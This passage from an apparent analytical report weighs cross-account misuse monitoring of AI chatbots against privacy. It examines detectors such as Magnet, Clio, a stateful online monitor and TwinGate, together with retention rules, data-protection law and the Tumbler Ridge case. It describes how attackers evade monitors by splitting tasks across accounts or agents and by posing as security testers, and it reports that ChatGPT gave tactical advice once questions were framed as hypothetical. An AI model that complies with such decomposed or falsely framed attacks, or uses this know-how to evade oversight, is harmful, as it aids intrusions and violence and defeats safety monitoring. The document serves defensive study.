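A component gets a weight of zero if both groups obtain it equally often, and a large positive weight if misusers obtain it 100 times as often. Adding the weights is valid only if the components are independent within each group, so the provider would still have to account for jobs that require several components. Isak and Dressman mention variable weights as future work.

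Weighting also makes capability and intent harder to distinguish. The fraudulent applicants' most revealing product was probably the extra persona acting as a reference. A monitor can recognise that as evidence of fraud only if it has information that the person is invented and that the user means to deceive an employer, because the text of the reference might be identical to an honest one.

For some harms, such as suicide, there are no components to count, and OpenAI's safety summaries record earlier warning signs instead. Mental health professionals helped the company decide when to write a summary, how much earlier context to consider and how long it should matter. A record of intent needs such a time limit because someone in crisis in March may be well by June, whereas a working program doesn't become less useful in the same way.

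### Harms that are not on the list

Magnet can recognise only attacks that experts have already broken into components. Isak and Dressman compare this to signature-based detection, in which security software looks for the marks of known threats. The approach suits threats that change slowly and can be carried out in only a few ways, but it works less well for fraud, because a fraudster can switch to a new scheme or substitute a component that is not on the list.

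The problem of decomposed misuse can also recur within a single component if attackers split a task more finely than the experts did. Magnet checks each session separately for complete components. If half of component B comes from one session and half from another, the model may mark B as absent both times, leaving a zero for B in the union of the two vectors.

Some components may never pass through the provider's system, because an attacker can get them from another model or write them without help. Lowering the threshold from four components to three allows for one missing component, but it also flags more innocent users.

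An inventory is harder to correct than a log. If experts describe a new kind of fraud in June, a provider with the original conversations can search them for people who obtained its components in May, but a provider that kept only the old inventory cannot. A user who appeals on the grounds that the model never produced component C also needs the original output to prove it.

Isak and Dressman propose that providers track intent separately, so that an organisation can decide how much weight to give each signal. A provider could, for example, use the inventory to choose which accounts to examine, then have a reviewer read the conversations to learn what the components were for. That would give a web developer a fair chance of being cleared. But the provider would have to keep the conversations, and would lose much of the privacy benefit of storing only a list.

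## The case for looking across accounts

An attacker can evade checks on account histories by sending each step of a plan from a different account, so that no single history shows more than one step. But the provider still receives every step, and it can search traffic across all accounts for signs that the steps belong together.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the espionage campaign mentioned earlier. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

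The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. Their software gave separate Claude agents technical tasks, such as scanning a system for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and combined the results. Someone could see the attackers' purpose only by looking at the sessions together.

It is less clear what first exposed the attackers. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Anthropic identified the misuse by joining evidence from separate agent sessions. Anthropic itself reported only that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It also reported that the operation made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second, which a simple rate limit could detect without connecting any sessions. Looking across accounts clearly mattered once the investigation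 had begun, because Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning more accounts as it found them.

Anthropic does not say when the campaign started, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took. In November 2025 the company was still prototyping early-detection systems for autonomous cyberattacks and developing ways to investigate large distributed operations.

### Networks of fraudulent accounts

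Other operations have used far more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid the copying it alleges. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

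The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. The individual prompts looked ordinary too. In one typical prompt, which a consultant might also send, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, give insights based on real data and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic says the pattern became clear when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability.

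Anthropic also had evidence from outside the conversations. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent their traffic at coordinated times. It identified the company behind each campaign using IP addresses, other technical records and, in some cases, information from industry partners. The case supports looking across accounts, but it does not show that a provider could have found these networks from the text alone.

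Anthropic gives no detection times for these campaigns either. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the copying was under way and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. That was early enough to see MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release, but the campaign still produced more than 13 million exchanges.

Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a larger campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account, so volume alone might have drawn attention to many of them. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to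 an organisation and act against them together, because banning them one by one leaves the rest of the network running.

The same report describes a fraud that even a large collection of conversations might not have revealed. An app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. Customers were told that the people on the apps were real and were charged to keep messaging them. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion service, and Anthropic says the deception was not visible in any single exchange. Grouping the conversations would have revealed thousands of similar romantic chats, but recognising the fraud would have required information about the apps.

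An account can also contain more than one person's activity. Anthropic traced a grant application for poxvirus research to an account used to resell access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. Treating that account's whole history as one user's would have mixed the researcher's requests with everybody else's.

### Grouping conversations after the fact

Anthropic already had a system, called Clio, for finding patterns in large collections of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in a December 2024 paper. A language model first summarises each conversation. Clio converts the summaries into embeddings and groups nearby ones, and a model writes a name and description for each group. Staff can then look through the groups without reading the conversations.

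A vague description such as "help with writing" would hide misuse. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, reproduces a prompt for this step. The prompt instructs the model to write two precise sentences and a name of at most ten words, to "assume neither good nor bad faith", and not to avoid describing harmful topics.

Unlike Magnet, Clio does not need a list of known attacks. In 2024 Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were writing spam to influence search results. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the accounts used similar prompts, which showed that they were working together.

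Because Clio sorts past conversations, it can lead to an investigation or a ban but cannot stop a reply. It also groups conversations by topic, so the steps of a plan that spans several topics may end up in different groups. Staff still have to notice that a group looks suspicious.

Later work has tried to raise alarms from grouping alone. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) used real WildChat logs to test a weekly monitor for distributed copying, treating each internet address as an account. The monitor summarises the topics each account asks about, compares them with the previous four weeks of traffic, and looks for a group of accounts whose topics have shifted together. Homework deadlines and shared templates also make innocent users' topics shift together, so the monitor raises an alarm only if the group stands out more than the most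 coordinated groups of earlier weeks.

Khilar added 50 colluding accounts to each test, each sending about as many queries as a typical user. On 17 weeks of logs held back for the final test, the cross-account monitor caught simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Monitors that judged one account at a time, which Khilar had tried on earlier weeks, caught essentially none. Each account was designed to look normal, so the improvement must have come from comparing accounts.

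The alarm was more useful for starting an investigation than for identifying every colluder. In the earlier weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of all the colluders. Other evidence could help find the rest. When Khilar assumed the provider already knew 30% of a campaign's accounts, perhaps from a shared payment card, searching for accounts with related topics recovered 96% to 100% of them. Those figures are optimistic, because the search also used the campaign's true size and thresholds fitted to the test data.

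Colluders were also unusually common in the test, making up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each sample. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught them reliably and kept false alarms rare. One version of the monitor worked well against campaigns on a narrow subject. It caught campaigns built from maths problems in 93% of weeks, but those built from a broad mixture of instructions in only 1%.

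Even a correct alarm may not indicate misuse, because the monitor detects a coordinated change of topic. In Khilar's simulations, harmless groups running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks. Text alone may not be enough to distinguish ordinary use from campaigns that pass on real customers' questions, as Anthropic says Moonshot's did.

### An online monitor that reads across accounts

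A weekly alarm comes too late for an attack that takes an afternoon. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, by a team under Davis Brown, who also led the work on Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, moves the grouping into live traffic. Each new request goes through five steps:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation around it and gives a suspicion score s between 0 and 1. This is the standard monitor, which a provider could also use alone.
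2. Another model converts the same text into an embedding, e.
3. The system compares e with the centre c<sub>j</sub> of each existing cluster and picks the closest, j* = arg max ⟨e, c<sub>j</sub>⟩. If even the closest is too different, the text starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the cluster and moves the centre slightly.
4. The cluster stores the text and its score, drops exact duplicates, and keeps the most suspicious entries at the top.
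5. If the evidence is strong enough, a second language model reads the new request beside the most suspicious earlier texts in the cluster, which may come from many accounts. It then allows or refuses the new request.

A request can reach the second model because its own score is high, though not high enough for an outright refusal. It can also get there because its cluster has gathered enough moderate scores. If s<sub>(1)</sub> is the highest score in the cluster, s<sub>(2)</sub> the next highest, and so on, the cluster qualifies when

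s<sub>(1)</sub> + s<sub>(2)</sub> + … + s<sub>(k)</sub> ≥ θ and s<sub>(k)</sub> ≥ φ

The provider tunes the number of texts k and the thresholds θ and φ on separate data. Suppose k is 4, θ is 2 and φ is 0.4. If four accounts each send one request scoring 0.55, the total is 2.2, so the second model reviews them together. One request at 0.95 and three at 0.35 add up to 2.0 but do not qualify, because the fourth-highest score is below 0.4. The φ threshold keeps a whole cluster from being reviewed because of one high-scoring request.

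The second model is instructed to give more weight to evidence that recurs across sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse merely because a text mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises.

This design avoids regrouping every stored transcript after each request, which would be far too slow, and comparing the request with all of them, which would take a lot of computation. If a provider had a million transcripts in 5,000 clusters, the monitor would compare each request with only the 5,000 clusters. Most requests never reach the second model, and about 99% took little longer than with the standard monitor.

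However, like Corll's persistence bonus, the sum doesn't help if every step scores zero, so it would probably miss the fraudulent job applicants. The steps must also be similar enough to fall into the same or related clusters. The method therefore works better for an operation that repeats similar technical work across accounts than for one whose steps are varied and ordinary.

### How well the online monitor worked

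To test the monitor, the researchers had a weaker model divide hacking exercises among GPT-5.2 agents in separate accounts. The weaker model solved none of the hard exercises alone, but 37% to 40% with the agents' help. Splitting the work across accounts also made the attacks harder to detect. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught essentially every attack split within one conversation, but only about 20% of those split across accounts.

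The researchers then hid the attacks in recorded traffic from harmless coding and web agents. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, and counted false positives by conversation.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Online | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
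| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Online | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The ranges cover several settings of the online monitor. At a hundred to one, the two monitors flagged the same share of harmless conversations, but the online monitor caught about 11 more campaigns in every hundred. It still missed a third of the campaigns.

A campaign counts as caught whether the refusal comes at the first step or the last, so the researchers also measured time to detection, the number of harmful steps completed before the first flag. When the monitor missed a campaign entirely, they used the campaign's full length. With a hundredfold background, their main figure for time to detection fell by nearly a third, from 37.2 steps for the standard monitor to 25.4 for the online one.

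That figure is labelled TTD<sub>99</sub>, which would normally mean the 99th percentile. If so, it describes the slowest cases, including campaigns that were never caught, and is a poor guide to a typical attack. The comparison also uses the 85% recall setting mentioned earlier, at which the online monitor caught many more campaigns than the standard one, so some of the reduction may come from a more sensitive threshold rather than from joining the accounts.

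The simulated traffic is a more serious limitation. All the harmful campaigns came from one kind of automated attacker working on hacking exercises. The researchers used only 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with fresh samples of harmless traffic. Their policy treated the exercises as forbidden, although they acknowledge that a real provider need not refuse them. Thousands of students may work on the same exercises in the same week. The harmless coding and web sessions probably included few such groups, so the test does little to show whether the monitor would mistake a class for a criminal network.

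Real attacks are also likely to be much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. The researchers report that the online monitor keeps its advantage as harmless traffic grows, but that the advantage narrows when the volume becomes very large. Their tests cannot show how large the advantage would be at a major provider's scale.

Six people with full knowledge of the monitor spent two months looking for weaknesses and found two main faults. Related activity could be split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous examples could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. The researchers responded by considering several related clusters together and by showing the second model only the most suspicious entries, without duplicates. The version described here includes these fixes, but the researchers accept that a determined attacker can still hide evidence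 and complete part of a task. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that such defences largely stopped standard repeated attacks but that attackers who adapted got past them.

### TwinGate

Ordinary embeddings can place the varied steps of a plan far apart. For example, a script that goes through a computer's folders may be part of ransomware but have little in common with the other parts.

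*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training an encoder, a model that produces embeddings, to place the parts of the same harmful goal close together. During training, the encoder also receives the complete goal, which gives the parts a common point to be placed near. The training pushes harmless requests away from the harmful groups but doesn't pull them toward each other, because grouping them could crowd ordinary subjects such as coding and creative writing into the same space as the attacks.

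Their system assumes that the provider knows nothing about who sent a request. It sees a single stream in which the parts of a plan are mixed with everyone else's questions. For request t, let v<sub>t</sub> be its embedding from an ordinary encoder and z<sub>t</sub> its embedding from the trained one. TwinGate compares both with those of all earlier requests j:

- If the largest v<sub>t</sub> · v<sub>j</sub> is above one threshold, the new request is nearly a repeat, and TwinGate copies its earlier decision.
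- Otherwise, if the largest z<sub>t</sub> · z<sub>j</sub> is above a second threshold, TwinGate blocks the request as part of the same harmful goal.
- If neither applies, it lets the request through.

The first check protects people who send common questions. Without it, two copies of the same harmless request would be so close together that the trained encoder could misclassify them as parts of an attack.

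The first part of a plan normally gets through because there is no earlier request to match it with. In a test with one version of each attack, TwinGate caught 77% of the harmful goals, and its first block came at request 2.65 on average. Requiring two matching earlier requests before blocking reduced recall to 73%. Requiring three reduced it to 51% and delayed the first block to request 4.11 on average.

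Acting on one match is faster, but the matching request may have come from another, innocent user. One of the researchers' examples is a plan to burn down a house for the insurance money, split into questions about overloaded circuits, old wiring and electrical cords. An electrician might ask the first question and a homebuyer the second. If the encoder places both near the same harmful goal, TwinGate will refuse the homebuyer because of what the electrician asked. Unlike the online monitor, TwinGate doesn't have a language model read the two requests together before the decision.

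Leaving out that step makes TwinGate fast. On four GPUs, it handled over 1,700 requests a second, and 99% of them took less than 300 milliseconds. One GPU could store the embeddings of six million requests. That is only 100 minutes of traffic at the storage test's rate of 1,000 requests a second, so a large provider would need more machines or a way to discard old entries. Merging similar requests helped. Performance held up well when the store had room for only a quarter of the traffic, but deteriorated noticeably at 15%.

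The full dataset contains 3.62 million requests. About 604,000 are separate harmless requests, and the rest belong to roughly 250,000 harmless goals and 8,681 harmful ones. The researchers used 80% of the data for training, 10% for choosing thresholds and 10% for the final test, and kept all requests for the same goal in the same set. The final test therefore included about 870 harmful goals, which is a large number for this field. TwinGate caught more than 76% of them while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

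TwinGate's false-positive rate was low, but it would probably be higher in real use. The researchers had removed every harmless request that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe, so the test left out many of the innocent questions most likely to trigger false alarms, such as a toxicologist's. The attacks were also somewhat uniform, because the same three models had split up all the harmful goals using one method. When the researchers left one model's attacks out of training and tested on those alone, performance fell only slightly. That suggests TwinGate can detect attacks from a new model using the same method, but it is weaker evidence about a person who plans an attack differently.

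### Why the two sets of figures cannot be compared

TwinGate's false-positive rate (below 0.2%) and the online monitor's (1.47% to 4.30%) are not directly comparable, because the two teams counted different things in different traffic.

| What the researchers measured | Online monitor | TwinGate |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Campaigns with at least one harmful request refused | Harmful goals with at least one part blocked |
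| False-positive rate | Share of harmless conversations flagged | Share of harmless requests blocked |
| Harmful cases | Agents working on hacking exercises | Split-up questions about many kinds of harm |
| Harmless cases | Recorded sessions of coding and web agents | Chat requests and split-up tasks, filtered for safety |

The whole difference could come from whether false positives are counted per request or per conversation. If TwinGate wrongly blocked 0.2% of requests and its mistakes were independent, it would interrupt about 3.9% of harmless 20-request conversations. The figure would be lower if the mistakes clustered in a few conversations, and higher for longer agent sessions.

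The two recall figures seem more comparable, since both count a success when the monitor stops any part of a plan. But Sun and colleagues trained their encoder on thousands of attacks made the same way as the test attacks, while the online monitor used general-purpose models and needed examples only to tune its settings. TwinGate also had to recognise goals from short questions, whereas the online monitor had access to an agent's actions and their results. Only a test of both on the same traffic could show which catches more misuse for the same number of interrupted users.

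## The case for limiting how much is joined together

Monitoring whole conversations or account histories instead of single messages means keeping and examining more records, nearly all of them about people who have done nothing wrong. Privacy advocates object to this even when the monitor makes no mistakes, because they think people are harmed by the existence of the record and by knowing that somebody may examine it.

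### What a joined history reveals

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) that combining facts can reveal something new about a person, even when each fact reveals little by itself. Suppose a user asks how long a medicine stays in the blood, a month later asks which clinics open on Saturdays, and then asks how to redirect post from a shared address. Together, the questions suggest that the user is hiding an illness from someone at home, although the user never mentioned being ill.

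Solove treats secondary use, which means using information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, as a separate harm. On this view, someone who saves a conversation to reread it has not agreed to have it searched for signs of wrongdoing, so account monitoring isn't justified just because chatbots already save old conversations for their users.

Civil-liberties groups made similar arguments about telephone and internet records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy International helped to write *Necessary and Proportionate* (2013), a set of principles for government surveillance. *Necessary and Proportionate* warns that even records of who contacted whom, and when, can expose a person's medical conditions, political and religious views, and associations. Under its principles, governments should never make service providers retain data in advance. The European Union's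 highest court accepted part of this reasoning in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). It struck down a law requiring telecom companies to keep such records on everybody for at least six months, partly because the law covered people with no connection to serious crime.

Those arguments concern governments, and a chatbot company cannot arrest anyone. But a chat history contains what people wrote, and outsiders can sometimes force a company to hand it over. In 2025, during a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* that had nothing to do with misuse, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI told users that it normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld a further order that OpenAI give the publishers suing it 20 million conversations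 with identifying details removed. A provider's promise to use records only for safety does not prevent a court from ordering their disclosure for another purpose.

### People who expect to be watched

The legal scholar Neil Richards argues in *Intellectual Privacy* (2008) that people need to read, think and talk in confidence before they are ready to defend their ideas in public. If they expect to be watched, they may avoid a subject altogether, which researchers call a chilling effect.

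Jonathon Penney tested for a chilling effect in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). He compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when the public learned how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. He chose the articles using a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The data ran from January 2012 to August 2014.

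A simple before-and-after comparison could mistake a gradual decline for a reaction to the news. Penney instead used an interrupted time series, which has the general form

views<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>t + β<sub>2</sub>A<sub>t</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>(t − t<sub>0</sub>)A<sub>t</sub> + error

Here t is the month, t<sub>0</sub> is June 2013, and A<sub>t</sub> is 0 before that month and 1 afterwards. The coefficient β<sub>1</sub> measures the existing trend, β<sub>2</sub> any sudden jump or fall, and β<sub>3</sub> any lasting change in the trend. Penney found a sudden fall of nearly 30%, and the trend also worsened afterwards.

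This is fairly good evidence that news of surveillance changed what people read, but weaker evidence about chatbots. View counts cannot show who stopped reading or why, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. Penney also studied monitoring by a government, which people may fear more than monitoring by a company. But a Wikipedia reader needs no account, while a chatbot user often types personal details into a service that has their name. The effect on chatbot use could therefore be larger or smaller than on Wikipedia, and a provider would struggle to notice it, because questions people decide not to ask don't appear in its logs.

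### How long companies keep conversations and scores

The companies publish different retention periods for ordinary chats, flagged chats and classifier scores. The periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for developers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google's *Gemini*. The last two rows come from a March 2025 version of Google's privacy page for Gemini, so those periods may have changed.

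| Record | Usual period |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI developer platform: prompts, answers and classifier outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Claude, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude developer platform: prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Claude, chats flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years |
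| Claude, classifier scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Gemini, saved chats | 18 months by default; the user can change this |
| Gemini, chats with activity saving turned off | Up to 72 hours |
| Gemini, chats that human reviewers have read | Up to 3 years |

All three companies make exceptions for legal duties or safety. OpenAI can keep a deleted ChatGPT conversation for longer because of "security or legal obligations", and its help page gives no maximum. On its developer platform, it can keep data for more than 30 days if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. The 30-day figure is therefore a better guide to how long ordinary conversations are kept than to how long suspicious ones are.

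Deleting chats or turning off activity saving also gives users only partial control. Under Google's 2025 terms, Google kept chats that a reviewer had read even after the user deleted them, though it stored them separately from the user's account. As of May 2026, Google used chats to protect itself and the public even when a user had turned activity saving off, and human reviewers could be involved.

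Access rules matter as much as how long the data is kept. Anthropic says that, by default, none of its staff can read the conversations it stores for business customers who must accept 30-day retention on its most capable models. A small set of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. These rules meaningfully limit casual snooping but not automated analysis, which is the purpose of keeping the data.

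### What zero-retention contracts leave out

Business customers can negotiate stricter terms, but "zero data retention" has several exceptions. OpenAI's version doesn't cover stored conversations, uploaded files, batch jobs or the training of custom models. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review regardless of the contract.

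After written notice, OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models and replace it with Private Retention or Safety Retention. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. Safety Retention requires a reasonable need to investigate or prevent severe risks.

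The older of Anthropic's two zero-retention arrangements has similar gaps. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it doesn't cover uploaded files, outside integrations, flagged content, material under a legal hold, or batch jobs, which the company keeps for 29 days. It also excludes most of Anthropic's ready-made products for teams and businesses and, unless the company expressly agrees, the models under its 30-day rule. Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

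Anthropic has since softened its retention requirement. Its *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption that lets eligible organisations use Fable models in internal applications without data retention. On Amazon's cloud, the exemption runs until the end of December 2026. After that, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon will keep all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and Amazon staff may review what the classifiers flag.

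These contracts protect organisations, and someone who asks Claude about an illness on a personal subscription cannot sign one. The nearest equivalent in ChatGPT is a temporary chat, which OpenAI may still keep for 30 days. If the civil-liberties argument is right, this arrangement is the wrong way round, because banks get more protection than the people most likely to confide something personal.

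### The tests in data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to process personal data only for a stated purpose and on a recognised legal basis. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists preventing fraud, illegal activity and misuse as a purpose, "including by monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". A company can often rely on its legitimate interests as the legal basis, but it must then show that the processing is necessary for those interests and that the rights of those affected do not outweigh them.

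The principle of data minimisation requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, so the evidence on detection is legally important. If a session monitor catches nearly as much of some kind of misuse as an account monitor, a provider will struggle to show that it needs the account's history. Its case is much stronger where every step of a plan looks harmless alone. Azarafrooz's results weaken the case for keeping everything, since Claude caught more attacks from a filtered memory than from the full log. The results are not conclusive, because the filter still has to read each message before it can discard it.

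Under the GDPR's separate test of storage limitation, a company may keep data that identifies people only as long as its purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of days, so a provider needs a reason for each period it chooses. Keeping data for a month might be easy to justify for linking the steps of an attack. Keeping a classifier score for seven years needs a different reason, such as recognising a repeat offender.

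Joining records can also trigger stricter legal rules. The GDPR gives special protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and a company's legitimate interests are not enough to justify processing it. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that this protection also covers information that reveals such facts indirectly. A provider that infers an illness from several innocuous questions may therefore be handling health data even if no message mentions the illness. It is less clear how far this applies when the monitoring has a different purpose.

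Article 22 limits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. Exceptions exist, for example where a contract makes the decision necessary, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. Two rulings from 2023 suggest that a provider cannot avoid this rule by adding a token human:

- In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.
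- An Amsterdam appeal court considered drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud. It found that the human involvement amounted to little more than a symbolic act.

The Uber case closely parallels an account ban, though the drivers had lost their source of income. Whether losing a chatbot is similarly significant probably depends on what the person used it for, and a freelance programmer would have a better argument that it is than someone who used it for recipes.

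In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney–client privilege did not cover a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect the exchanges and disclose them to the authorities, so the defendant could not reasonably expect them to stay confidential.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed a ChatGPT account belonging to the shooter almost eight months earlier and had not told the police.

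Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter on February 26 that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to inform the police. The company banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its test for a referral to the police.

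Israel National News, summarising a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, says the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Some employees urged OpenAI to contact the authorities, but its leaders decided against it.

After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary acknowledged that the company's existing system for recognising people who return after a ban had missed the shooter. OpenAI gave the police information about both accounts after the shooting.

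The contents of the second account are less certain. In September 2026 the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were excerpts from the conversations, without disclosing its sources. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine reported that OpenAI closed the first account after the user sought advice about mass killings at a real shopping mall. It also reported that ChatGPT gave the second account tactical advice once the user presented the questions as hypothetical. OpenAI did not respond to the news agency's requests for comment.

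OpenAI has since loosened its test for contacting the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. Some of these changes seem to predate the shooting, because the letter says the company began working with the experts several months earlier. After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of its automated thresholds.

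The case is a strong argument for wider monitoring. A ban had little value if the user could open another account and continue. If OpenAI had connected the accounts in 2025, reviewers could have seen that a user banned over violence had returned. If the *Mother Jones* excerpts are genuine, the user also got the more dangerous help through the second account, and a monitor that treated that account as new had no basis for giving it extra scrutiny.

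Opponents can point out that OpenAI already had enough information when it first had to decide. Its system had flagged the user, and people had read the conversations and considered calling the police. The company later changed its answer by changing its criteria, without needing any more history. British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on a similar view of the failure. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026), the province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy". It's unclear whether a call would have, since that depends on what the police would have done.

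Privacy law would probably not have prevented the call. Canada's federal privacy law for private companies lets them disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but doesn't require them to.

Looser referral criteria do harm that can't be measured from this case. The public knows about this account because its owner killed eight people, but not about the users who wrote similar things and hurt nobody. O'Leary gave no figure for how many of those users OpenAI would now report. Some may be novelists. Others may be seeking help with violent thoughts, and a visit from armed police could endanger them. If such people learn that a chatbot may report them, some will stop confiding in it, and the provider will lose the warning signs it hopes to find.

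Outsiders have had trouble checking OpenAI's decision. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The police said every company they asked for information had complied. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is running a separate investigation, ordered OpenAI to produce documents. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported in October that the company had asked a court to review the order. People who want limits on surveillance also need some record of how companies use it, because investigators cannot assess a decision once the evidence is gone.

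### What each compromise gives up

Most proposals in this debate would let the provider join some records but try to reduce what it learns. Each makes some misuse harder to detect, and the kind of misuse differs between proposals.

A provider can keep scores and delete the text. This protects much of what a user wrote while still letting the provider notice someone who keeps triggering a classifier. But the provider will miss plans whose steps all score near zero, and old scores, like Magnet's inventory, don't help it search for a newly discovered scheme. Scores can also be unfair to the user, because a short label such as "violence, 0.9" may look worse than the conversation did. Anthropic may keep the score of a flagged chat for up to five years after deleting the chat, and during that time nobody can check whether the classifier was right.

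Short windows mainly give up slow attacks. Suppose a plan has k steps, spread at random over a period of T days, and the provider keeps records for w days. With r = w/T, and w no longer than T, the chance that all the steps fall within one window is

P = kr<sup>k−1</sup> − (k − 1)r<sup>k</sup>

If four steps are spread at random over 90 days, the chance that they all fall within some 30-day window is about 11%. For two steps it is 56%. A monitor might not need every step, but a patient attacker can also space the steps further apart. Limiting the window loses much less when an operation moves quickly. Even a window of a few days would have held a great many of the requests in the 2025 espionage campaign.

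Joining records only for a few severe harms seems easier to defend, because the benefit per record is greater and the provider has less reason to examine everything else. OpenAI limited its safety summaries this way. Anthropic's planned system for business customers would look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for stolen login details. A provider that stopped there would give up on detecting most fraud. It would also still have to scan ordinary conversations to find the ones in its categories, so the limit would reduce how much it stores more than how much it scans.

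Machine-written summaries, which Anthropic's Clio also relies on, spare staff from reading whole conversations. Any later judgement about misuse then depends on what the model included in the summary, which may leave out a detail that looked routine at the time. Summaries are also less private than they seem. A note that a user "appears to be hiding a pregnancy" reveals more than the three conversations behind it, because the model has already combined their details into a conclusion.

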